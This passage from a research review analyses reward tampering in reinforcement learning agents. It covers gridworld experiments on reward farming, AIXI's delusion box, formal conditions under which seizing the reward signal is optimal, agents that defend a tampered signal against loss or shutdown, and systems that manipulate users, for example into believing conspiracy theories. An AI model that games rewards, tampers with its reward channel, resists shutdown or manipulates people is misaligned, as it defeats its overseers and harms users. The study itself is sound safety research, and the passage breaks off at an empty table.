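Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argue that bounded objectives reduce the incentive for extreme optimisation. An agent that wants as much of something as possible always has a reason to take more extreme steps, but an agent penalised for too much as well as too little has a reason to stop. They also expect bounded objectives to weaken Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once someone optimises it.

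Pihlakas and Pyykkö built gridworld tests with bounded rewards. In one, an agent loses points if it is either hungry or overfed, so it fails if it eats as much as it can. In another it also needs water, and extra food cannot make up for thirst. A further test adds gold, which the agent can collect without limit. The total reward is then unbounded, even though the rewards for food and water are bounded. They suggest treating safety needs as constraints that gold cannot outweigh, and giving unlimited rewards diminishing returns.

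One objection is that a cap limits how much an agent can gain from extreme behaviour but not how far it will go for a small gain. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin could still build walls around the bin to raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.99%. It has a reason not to build them only if doing so means giving up something else it values.

### Metoyer's capped reward

Metoyer tested whether a cap stops a standard learning algorithm from exploiting a reward. The agent has three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each is a number from 0 to 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount g on each step. A view that is new in that episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1, while picking up an object or opening a door lowers the corresponding need by 1, effectively to zero. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, and the agent's reward is the task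 reward plus the fall in drive.

At the start, the drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Ignoring growth, picking up the key gives a reward of 0.25 and a new view gives 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09. The reset is a seventh action that does nothing in the other runs. Pressing it here gives the full 0.75 on the first step.

For an episode of T steps, the return from relief is

0.75 − (1−γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_{T−1}) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T

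The terms Metoyer subtracts are never negative, so no policy can get more than 0.75 from relief. Resets don't raise this limit, because they only set the next drive to zero, which the formula already allows. An episode without success earns no task reward, so its total return is also at most 0.75.

This does not show that solving the task is better, because the needs grow while the agent walks to the goal. Metoyer therefore computed the shortest solutions for 200 random layouts each of DoorKey, the key-and-door task, and KeyCorridor, in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The solutions took 9 to 26 steps in DoorKey and 14 or 15 in KeyCorridor.

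These solutions beat the cap on every layout except 35 of the 200 DoorKey layouts at the fastest growth, g = 1/20. Adding one extra drop and re-grab of the key raised the lowest return there to 0.97. With the reset available, the lowest return was 1.46, so on every sampled layout the best policy solves the task.

### What the trained agents did

The agents learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected and makes the better ones more likely. Many versions of PPO also rescale these estimates within each small batch of data, which Metoyer calls normalisation. Each run lasted two million steps and counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end.

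| Task, need growth and normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160, on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160, off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160, on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey with normalisation, agents with only the task reward solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs at the slower growth rate raised this to 20, and then also adding the reset lowered it to 1.

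The agents with the reset did not settle into pressing it repeatedly. Median policy entropy, a measure of randomness, was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings, close to the maximum of 1.95 for a policy that chooses among the seven actions at random. Such a policy would press the reset on 14% of steps. The trained agents pressed it on 6% and 10% of steps at the slower growth rate and on 27% and 19% at the faster one. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%.

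Even so, they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum relief when Metoyer replayed them on the 200 layouts. A policy that presses occasionally at random keeps the needs low, so the agent had little more relief to gain. But the agent's total return, about 0.7, was less than half that of the best solutions. In a simplified grid, Metoyer computed that the reset adds only 0.012 to the best return at the slower growth rate and 0.048 at the faster one. From the incentives alone, one would have predicted an agent that presses once or twice and then reaches the goal.

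### Why learning might fail

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. Each press gives relief immediately, while a nearly random agent seldom reaches the goal. With normalisation, the frequent relief would set the scale of each batch and outweigh the rare success. The agents did reach the goal, typically after about 27,000 steps, but most never learned to return to it.

The reset may also cause failures by removing the guidance that made the needs useful. Under the reward formula, picking up the key gives 0.25 at the start of an episode but almost nothing just after a press, because no need is left to relieve. This could explain the failures without normalisation, where agents with only the task reward solved none of 20 runs, but it cannot fully explain the failures with normalisation, where such agents solved 11 of 20.

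### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a price for each press, in DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation.

| Price per press | Solved | Steps with a press | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

In the simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty for pressing exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer did not test any penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the penalty at which the trained agents recover is unknown.

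A rough calculation suggests why a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough. An agent that presses on one step in seven throughout a long episode incurs a total discounted penalty of about 14 times the penalty for a single press. The total is 0.14 when each press is penalised by 0.01, but 1.4 when each is penalised by 0.1, which is nearly twice the maximum relief. Agents with the 0.1 penalty still learned more slowly than agents without the reset, and 7 of the 20 still pressed at least once per episode on average. The remedy also requires a designer who can detect every press, and a designer who can do that could often block the action altogether.

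### Farming depended on the task

Agents farmed reward in DoorKey even without the reset, mostly by dropping the key and picking it up again. With normalisation, the number of runs with farming rose with the growth rate of the needs, from none of 20 at 1/160 to 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. Faster growth makes each repeated pick-up more valuable, although the policies lost reward overall. Without normalisation, no agent farmed this capped reward.

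By contrast, when an uncapped bonus paid a fixed amount for every event, all 20 agents without normalisation farmed it, making about 297 pick-ups per episode. In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pick-ups early in training, but nearly all of them stopped. At the fastest growth rate, the median peak was 28 pick-ups per episode. Every KeyCorridor run without the reset ended with the task solved.

### Nine predictions that failed

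Before each round of experiments, Metoyer wrote down what should happen. Of 23 hypotheses, 14 held and 9 did not.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A formula based on growth, γ and bonus size predicts farming | Lowering γ to 0.95 should have left at most 2 farmers in 10, but 7 farmed |
| Agents with one-time bonuses do not count as farmers | All 10 did, because they had not learned the task and their long episodes contained many repeats |
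| Farming sets in before the agent finds the goal | Early starts near the goal left 10 farmers in 20, against 9 without them |
| Larger bonuses cause more farming, and normalisation removes this effect | Without normalisation, nobody farmed at any bonus size |
| Needs that grow back speed up learning | Agents first solved the task after about 312,000 steps, against 283,000 without growth |
| Normalisation leads to more repeated pressing | All agents with a free reset pressed repeatedly, with or without it |
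| At a price of 0.1, most agents keep pressing and fail | All 20 solved the task |
| Farming also appears in KeyCorridor | No agent was farming at the end of training |
| Many agents partly learn to reach the goal and then lose the skill | Only 7 of 77 did |

The prediction about growing needs failed, which suggests that the benefit came from the first time each need was relieved. A later version of the simpler one-time bonuses solved DoorKey in 20 of 20 runs, matching the best result with needs.

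The results come from two small gridworlds and one algorithm, PPO. Metoyer made the comparison with the 0.75 cap only after the experiments. The reset was available on every step. Apart from normalisation, PPO's settings hardly varied, and one of them, a small bonus for random behaviour, may matter a great deal for agents whose policies stayed almost completely random.

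## When taking over the reward signal is the best policy

The reset in Metoyer's grid added little to the best possible return. Tampering is far more valuable if it sets the observed reward to its maximum and keeps it there. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analysed this case for ideal agents modelled on AIXI.

### AIXI and the delusion box

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learning agent that starts without knowing its environment. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far and weights a program of L bits by 2⁻ᴸ, so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over these programs. No computer can carry out this calculation, but the definition is useful for theory because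 if such an agent neglects its task, the cause must be what it maximises or its initial beliefs, not poor learning.

The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each action includes a program that the box applies to the world's output before the agent observes it. The initial program changes nothing. Rewards are part of the observation and lie between 0 and 1, so the agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1 and leave the rest of the observation unchanged.

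*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside and does not expect the game to modify the player. The delusion box fits this picture because it is part of the game, and the agent learns about it the same way it learns about anything else there.

### How probable the box has to be

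Let P be the probability that the agent gives to a working box, and r̄ the average reward per step that it expects if a box exists and it leaves the box alone. Trying to set the reward to 1 is worth at least P per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds without a box. Leaving the box alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1−P), even if worlds without a box always pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

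P > Pr̄ + (1−P), which means P > 1/(2−r̄)

The threshold is 0.667 for r̄ = 0.5, 0.909 for r̄ = 0.9 and 0.990 for r̄ = 0.99. The better an agent is doing at its task, the surer it must be that the box exists before it gives the task up. These thresholds are conservative because they combine the worst case for trying with the best case for not trying. If the task also yields r̄ in worlds without a box, the agent tries as soon as P exceeds r̄, so the threshold in the first example falls from 0.667 to 0.5.

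Ring and Orseau support their results with arguments that, as Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions*, are not complete proofs. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to make P as high as necessary, but this assumption can fail. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated an approximation of AIXI that began with a strong belief that the neighbouring cells were traps with a penalty of 5 per step forever. The penalty for waiting in the corner was only 1 per step, so the agent never moved and never learned that there were no traps. An agent with such beliefs would not discover a delusion box either.

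The reward agent in this argument gives equal weight to each of the next m steps and no weight to anything later, instead of using a discount factor. This m-step window moves forward with the agent, as in Lattimore and Hutter's example of the agent that waits forever. The bound still holds with ordinary discounting if the box works from the first step. Multiplying all values by 1−γ makes a constant reward of 1 worth 1, and r̄ becomes the discounted average reward for leaving the box alone, so the inequality is the same.

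### Goals, predictions and knowledge

Ring and Orseau compare the reward agent with three others, which differ from it only in what they maximise and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it maximises | Weight on future steps | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward in its observations | Equal within a window of m steps | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | A single success, judged from its observations | Halves with each step | Produces the shortest observations that count as success |
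| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Equal within a window of m steps | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | The weight of the programs it has ruled out | Only the step m steps ahead | Does not use it consistently |

The goal-seeking agent's weights are ordinary discounting with γ = 1/2. If the box can produce a convincing success in 3 steps with probability P, and a real success takes 10 steps, faking it is worth at least P/2³ and achieving it is worth 1/2¹⁰. The agent prefers the box once P exceeds 1/2⁷, or about 0.8%. For any discount factor γ, the threshold is γ⁷, which is 0.48 at γ = 0.9 and 0.93 at γ = 0.99. A more patient agent needs to be surer that the box will work, because the box's only advantage here is an earlier success.

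Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining weight of the prediction-seeking agent's hypotheses. Learning a complicated world with a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ may therefore take about 100 errors. All the worlds that contain a box have a larger combined weight. If that combined weight is 2⁻¹⁰, the agent may be convinced that there is a box after about 10 errors. It can then make the box output zeros, and the agent can predict zeros from then on.

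The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing about the world from a program it wrote itself, so it does better by looking at the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that such an agent may prefer real observations if the box cannot generate random ones and the agent cannot predict the world. A box with a source of randomness could attract it as the noisy TV attracts a curious agent. Aslanides observed something similar without a box. Two agents that sought unpredictable observations stopped exploring a grid when they found a cell that gave reward at random, while an agent that maximised expected information gain kept exploring.

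### Tampering that is always available

Africa and Ting prove a simple result for agents with a discount factor. Observed rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the proof needs three assumptions:

- A tampering action gives an expected observed reward of 1, whatever the state of the world.
- No task-focused action gives an expected observed reward above some limit r_task, which is less than 1.
- The tampering action is available in every state.

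An agent that tampers at every step has a value of 1/(1−γ), the highest possible. An agent that takes a task-focused action first gets at most r_task on that step. Afterwards it can get at most 1/(1−γ), counted from the next step, so its total is at most r_task + γ/(1−γ). The difference is at least

1/(1−γ) − γ/(1−γ) − r_task = 1 − r_task

which is positive. Every task-focused action is therefore worse than tampering, in every state and for every γ from 0 up to 1. With r_task = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, tampering is worth 100, and doing one step of the task first is worth at most 99.9.

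The discount factor drops out because the agent can tamper immediately and without losing any reward. If it works for one step instead, it gives up 1 − r_task of reward now and its later opportunities stay the same. These assumptions nearly hold for a language model whose reward is the grade it gives its own answers, which Africa and Ting go on to test, but not for a robot that first has to find the computer that stores its reward.

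### When tampering takes time

Suppose the agent needs d steps to take over the signal and earns nothing during them. Afterwards it receives 1 per step forever, while the task would pay r̄ per step. Tampering is worth γᵈ/(1−γ) and the task is worth r̄/(1−γ), so tampering is the best policy if

γᵈ > r̄

For r̄ = 0.9 and d = 10, γ has to exceed about 0.9895. The table gives the threshold for other cases.

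| Reward per step from the task | 1 step to tamper | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.9931 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9895 | 0.9989 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9990 | 0.9999 |

Deciding whether to tamper is again a choice between a near reward cycle and a far one. The tampered state is a reward cycle one step long. Its value is 1/(1−γ), the highest any path can have when no reward exceeds 1, so the agent never gains by leaving it. An agent with γ close enough to 1 enters the cycle with the highest average reward it can reach, so it tampers whenever it is sure to succeed and the task's average reward is below 1.

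The threshold falls if the agent can keep earning reward while it prepares. With a reward of 0.8 per step during the ten steps of preparation, tampering is better at any γ above about 0.933. If the agent can prepare without losing any reward, tampering is better at every γ above zero.

The risk of failure can deter even a very patient agent, but only if failure is permanent. Suppose the attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent with no reward forever. Taking over the signal is then better only if pγᵈ > r̄, so with r̄ = 0.9 even the most patient agent leaves the signal alone unless its chance of success is above 90%. If the agent loses only the ten steps when it fails and can try again, a 10% chance is enough for any γ above about 0.9989. Shutting an agent down after a failed attempt could therefore deter it where a delay would not, provided the task's reward is high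 enough.

A designer can also limit the reward available from tampering. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) considers an agent whose reward is the number of paperclips that a sensor reports, and caps the reward at a high estimate of what the agent could actually produce, for example 5,000 per step. The cap doesn't change how much production the agent loses by diverting resources to tampering. Suppose the agent makes 4,500 per step and would have to spend ten steps tampering instead of producing. If a falsified sensor could report a million per step, honest production would yield only 0.45% of the maximum reward, and the agent would tamper at any γ above about 0.58. With the cap, it would tamper only if γ exceeded 0.9895. However, the cap has to remain accurate as the agent's abilities change, and a patient enough agent still tampers if its honest output is below the cap.

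### Short horizons and accidental discovery

For an agent with a fixed window of m steps, tampering yields more reward if m − d > r̄m. With r̄ = 0.9 and d = 10, the window must be longer than 100 steps. If the falsified reward is enormous, the agent only needs to plan far enough ahead to reach it. Aslanides put a tile in a grid that replaced every later reward with about 10¹⁶. The agent planned six steps ahead and at first searched for the ordinary reward. Once the tile was within six steps, it stopped searching and went straight to the tile.

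In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) used grids from 7 to 20 cells wide and added tiles that rewrite the reward function, the observations or the function that produces the observations. Their agents sometimes missed the chance to tamper, but they tampered consistently when the planner looked far enough ahead.

A short horizon is an unreliable safeguard because an agent can take the first steps toward a reward hack for other reasons. *MONA* (2025) notes that even when a hack takes more steps than the agent plans ahead, the agent may take the first few if they happen to earn a high reward, and then be close enough to plan the rest. Aslanides's agent came within range of the tile in this way, while looking for something else. *MONA* still considers it highly unlikely that short-sighted agents would find and exploit long reward hacks in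 the real world, where it is hard to produce outcomes that look good but are undesirable.

Similar mathematics applies when the agent changes the person who gives the reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show a user conspiracy theories. The user rates the first exposure at −100 but then becomes a believer and rates each later one at 100. If doing nothing gives a reward of 0, influencing the user yields more total reward over three or more steps, or, with discounting, whenever γ is above 0.5.

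Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for finite deterministic worlds with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the agent can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than without it, then influencing the reward is optimal for a long enough horizon, even if doing so lowers reward at first. They also give an example in which a longer horizon discourages such influence. Clickbait raises a user's engagement at once but makes the user lose trust in later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, but one that looks further ahead does not, because it takes the later loss of trust into account.

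### What the agent does after the takeover

An agent that already receives the maximum reward can gain nothing more per step, but it can still lose what it has. Ring and Orseau examine this by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They compare the reward agent with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 on each step on which its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that the two behave identically under these conditions:

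- The agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output zero.
- The agent can falsify its reward and still observe everything else that the world outputs.
- The agent knows its environment and acts optimally.

The agent sets its reward to 1 while its original program is intact, and the reward is 0 when the simpleton has replaced that program. The reward is therefore 1 on exactly the steps where the survival agent's utility is 1. Since both agents look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to approach the same behaviour, but they do not prove it.

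The second condition matters because it lets the agent watch for threats while it receives the false reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations with false ones, so they cannot see threats while they use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to stay intact, but survival alone is not enough, since an intact agent can still fail to learn anything.

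How much an agent will do to protect its reward depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose a tampered agent has a 1% chance per step of permanently losing its reward, and it could build a defence that lowers this to 0.1%. At γ = 0.99, the defence raises the value of its position from 50.3 to 91.0. If the agent is safe while it builds, it would give up as many as 59 steps of reward for the defence. At γ = 0.9, the value rises only from 9.17 to 9.91, and the agent would not give up even one step.

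The survival result also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as the point after which an agent observes nothing, and prove that for a reward-maximising agent, dying is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever another action has positive value, but if all rewards are negative, it seeks death whenever it can.

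Subtracting 1 from every reward would normally leave the ranking of plans unchanged, but the value of death stays at 0. For the earlier case with r̄ = 0.9, ten steps to tamper and γ = 0.99, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 90.0 | −10.0 |
| Tamper | 90.4 | −9.6 |
| Die at once | 0 | 0 |

On the second scale, the agent prefers death to both tampering and work. If it has already tampered, it receives 0 per step, as it would if dead, and has no reason to protect itself. Ring and Orseau set rewards between 0 and 1 and give the simpleton 0, which is why their agent acts to survive.

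Martin and colleagues also show that AIXI grows more confident of its survival the longer it lives, whatever the true danger. For example, an agent might start with equal belief in a safe world and in one that kills it with 10% probability at each step. After it survives 20 steps, its belief in the dangerous world falls to about 11%, even if that world is the real one. It may still believe that actions it has never tried are deadly, so it might take few precautions on its usual path and avoid everything else.

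AIXI's definition also doesn't cover a world that can rewrite the agent. Ring and Orseau store the agent's program inside the environment but run it on an infinitely fast computer outside. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. They prove that if an adversary chooses the actions, this version can fail to learn even a world that simply copies each action back to it. It is unknown whether it also fails when it chooses its own actions. The survival argument is therefore best read as describing what a tampered agent would value, and leaves open how a physical machine would act on those values.

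In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach a similar conclusion about the incentive to tamper by a different argument. If a large reward is meant to indicate that the world is in a good state, the agent may conclude that the good state is the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers write that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. Besides an incentive to tamper, that claim requires that the agent be able to overpower people and gain enough from the extra security to make the attempt worthwhile. In the example above, an agent with γ = 0.9 would not give up even one step of reward for a tenfold reduction in risk.

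### Which agents count as vulnerable

Majha and colleagues propose a formal definition of agents prone to wireheading. They call an agent dualistic if its actions affect only the state of the world, and partially embedded if its actions can also affect something else, such as its reward signal or its observations. An agent is wirehead-vulnerable if the set of policies for the partially embedded version differs from the set for the dualistic version, and strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common. Each condition must hold in every environment except simple ones where one of the two sets already contains all possible policies. Majha and colleagues explain that a vulnerable agent may sometimes wirehead and a strongly vulnerable one always does, but say it is unclear how to tell the two apart reliably.

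Suppose the sets in the definitions contain the agent's best policies. In the example with r̄ = 0.9 and ten steps to tamper, the dualistic agent cannot reach the signal, so its set contains only "work".

| Discount factor | Best policies when tampering is possible | Compared with the dualistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Work | Same set |
| 0.9¹ᐟ¹⁰, about 0.9895 | Work or tamper, with equal value | Different sets that overlap |
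| 0.99 | Tamper | No policy in common |

The agent is vulnerable but not strongly vulnerable only at the one discount factor where the two plans tie. This may be why the two classes are so hard to tell apart in practice.

Requiring the condition to hold in every environment causes a bigger problem. With γ = 0.99, the agent tampers if tampering takes 10 steps but works if it takes 20, because 0.99²⁰ is only 0.82. It therefore fails both definitions, although it wireheads in the first environment. For any γ below 1, a long enough delay makes the agent work, so under this reading no discounted agent is wirehead-vulnerable. The definitions are more useful when applied to an agent and an environment together. The agent with γ = 0.99 is then strongly vulnerable in the environment with a 10-step delay and not vulnerable in the one with a 20-step delay.

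## What an agent can learn from a reward signal that may be corrupted

The agents considered so far maximise the observed reward, so they value a false reward as much as an accurate one. An agent could instead aim for the true reward and use the observed reward only as evidence about it. It would then have no reason to tamper, provided it could tell which of its observations were false.

### The corrupt reward MDP

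Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add one component to the ordinary MDP, a corruption function C. In a state s with true reward Ṙ(s), the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The model has finitely many states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In uncorrupted states, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C_s returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. The boat that circles in the lagoon also fits the definition, because its observed reward is high and its true reward is zero. The model therefore covers both farming and wireheading.

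Corruption is harder to handle than random noise, which averages out over repeated visits. The shower gives the same false reading every time.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than it would if it knew which world it was in and followed the best policy for that world. Worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the worlds the agent considers possible.

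### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose an agent can stay in state A or state B, and observes a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. Two worlds would produce these observations:

| World | True reward in A | True reward in B | What the signal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 | Reports the true reward |
| Inverted | 0 | 1 | Reports 1 minus the true reward |

An agent that spends a share x of its time in A earns an average true reward of x in the honest world and 1−x in the inverted one. Its regret per step is 1−x in the honest world and x in the inverted one, so its worst-case regret is at least 1/2, which it can achieve by choosing at random. More experience doesn't help, because both worlds always give the same observations.

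Theorem 11 generalises the example. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where the true reward is 1−Ṙ(s) instead of Ṙ(s) and the corruption function keeps the observed reward the same. The agent therefore acts identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other.

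An agent therefore needs to assume something about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that designers have made certain states safe and that at most q of the remaining, "risky" states are corrupt. They rejected the assumption that observed and true rewards are always close, because all their examples violate it.

Even a strong version of this assumption doesn't prevent large losses. Suppose ten risky states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, at most two are corrupt, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. A Bayesian agent, which starts with probabilities for the possible worlds and updates them, visits every state and settles in the one with the highest expected true reward, say the state that shows 1.0. In one possible world, that state has a true reward of 0.1, and the state that shows 0.1 has a true reward of 1. The agent then gets 0.9 less per step than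 it could have, forever. With n risky states, the loss per step can reach 1−1/n, both for this agent and for one that maximises observed reward (Theorem 16).

This is a worst case, and an agent that rightly believes corruption is rare may do well in most worlds. But in the shower and boat race examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones a reward-maximising agent prefers, rather than a random set.

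### Judging a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while in that state, so if the reward it observes there is inflated, it has no observations from elsewhere to check it against. In decoupled reinforcement learning, as Everitt and colleagues call it, the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in other states.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If the agent observes the rewards of both states from each state, and gets 0 for A and 1 for B each time, those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. An ordinary agent observes only the reward of the state it is in. If it observes 0 in A and 1 in B, it can rule out only the case where A's true reward is 1 and B's is 0, since both observations would then be false.

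The agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a safe state, or from more than 2q states (Theorem 19). With q = 2, five states are enough, because at most two give a wrong value and at least three give the true one. If every state meets this condition and the agent can always reach any state from any other, it can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time. The Bayesian agent's regret per step then falls to zero (Theorem 20).

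The time bound in the proof is 4D|A|²ᴰ|S|³, where |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart, taking the quickest route. For a five-by-five grid with five actions, this is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. The bound is so high because the proof relies on a random walk to find each state.

Everitt and colleagues consider three sources of such data. In the first, a person evaluates situations carefully while the agent is back in a safe laboratory. In the second, the agent learns values from stories, which describe many states and are available in many places. They judge both to be realistic ways of meeting the condition. They are less confident about the third, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward from a person's actions, because those actions mostly reveal the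 value of nearby states.

In one counterexample, whenever the agent lets the person act in a certain state, it sees the person try to stay. Either the person likes the state, or the state distorts what the agent sees. Both explanations fit what the agent sees equally well, and no other state offers evidence about which is true. An agent that considers distortion less likely stays there forever, possibly against the person's wishes.

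The theorem also assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it observes a reward, so it doesn't cover a storyteller with the same bias everywhere. It doesn't cover corruption that the agent's own actions can change either, as with the delusion box. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* describes a related problem with human feedback. If the agent maximises a reward while still learning it from a person, it can raise the reward by manipulating the person.

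### Language models with a verified record

Even when the extra data settles the matter, an agent still has to use it correctly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested this with a game in which exactly one of two options pays a point and a scorekeeper reports each result. The first four reports are accurate. After that, the payouts may swap, the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result, both may happen, or neither may. If the reports flip, a swap and a lying scorekeeper explain them equally well, as in the two-world example.

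The prompt then adds a verified record of what round 5 or round 6 really paid. The rules state that a scorekeeper who starts lying never stops, so a single comparison shows whether it is honest. The models had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning. Nik Khah used 64 versions of the game in four wordings and measured how often each model was right:

| Situation | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
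|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, payouts unchanged | 84% | 62% | 74% |
| Honest, payouts swapped | 76% | 42% | 52% |
| Lying, payouts unchanged | 93% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Lying, payouts swapped | 94% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models caught nearly every lying scorekeeper but often accused honest ones. Some of the low scores may reflect trouble reading the prompt. With an honest scorekeeper and swapped payouts, Qwen 72B and Llama scored only 89% and 74% even when the prompt stated the answer, below the 90% minimum Nik Khah had set in advance. The strongest result came from Qwen 72B with nothing changed. It was right every time when the prompt stated the answer, but called the honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when it had to infer the answer from the record.

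Irrelevant details affected the models' verdicts on honest scorekeepers. The Qwen models were 24 to 35 percentage points less accurate when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5. Llama was 21 to 32 points less accurate when the later of the two answer letters stood for "honest". Neither detail changed accuracy on lying scorekeepers by more than 3.5 points. Even when the prompt stated that the scorekeeper was honest and included a record that matched the scorekeeper's report, Llama classified the scorekeeper as lying 29% of the time.

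False accusations matter most when corruption is rare. If 10 of 100 scorekeepers lie, a model with Qwen 72B's error rates catches all 10 but also accuses about 34 honest ones, so fewer than a quarter of its accusations are correct. An agent that acted on these accusations would often reverse an accurate signal.

The models also usually failed to act on a correct verdict. In a separate prompt that did not include the model's earlier verdict, Nik Khah asked which of two new options pays. If the scorekeeper lies, the right choice is the option it reported as losing. In games where a model had correctly identified the liar, the Qwen models chose that option 12% to 20% of the time and Llama 37% to 44%. All three models date from 2024, and Nik Khah did not test whether written reasoning would help.

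*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment on corrupted rewards during training that replaced the correct answers to a share of 2,048 training problems with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still did well on new problems when nearly all the training answers were wrong, while Llama models earned high reward but generalised less well. The false answers could hardly have taught the Qwen models to solve the problems, so their ability to do so probably came from earlier training.

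### Choosing at random among good states

An agent that cannot check its rewards can still avoid relying on a single state. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has the agent pick at random among good options instead of taking the best. In Everitt and colleagues' simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

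Suppose at most q of n states are corrupt and the agent knows of no safe ones. Everitt and colleagues also assume that good states are common: for every δ, at most a share δ of the states have a reward below δ. At least (1−δ)n states then reach the threshold, and at most q of them are corrupt, so the expected true reward per step is at least

δ [1 − q/((1−δ)n)]

A higher threshold δ selects uncorrupted states with higher rewards, but fewer of them, so corrupt states can make up a larger share of the selection. If at most q of the n states are corrupt, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √(q/n))².

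| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold | Guaranteed true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

How often an agent ends up in a corrupt state can depend on whether it randomises over actions or over states. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward just below 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1. An agent that sometimes acts at random still spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. A quantiliser chooses between the two states at random, so it has an even chance of ending up in the uncorrupted one.

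Everitt and colleagues tested this in a 25-tile grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the other tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. The last row gives the expected true reward from choosing uniformly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
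|---|---|---|---|
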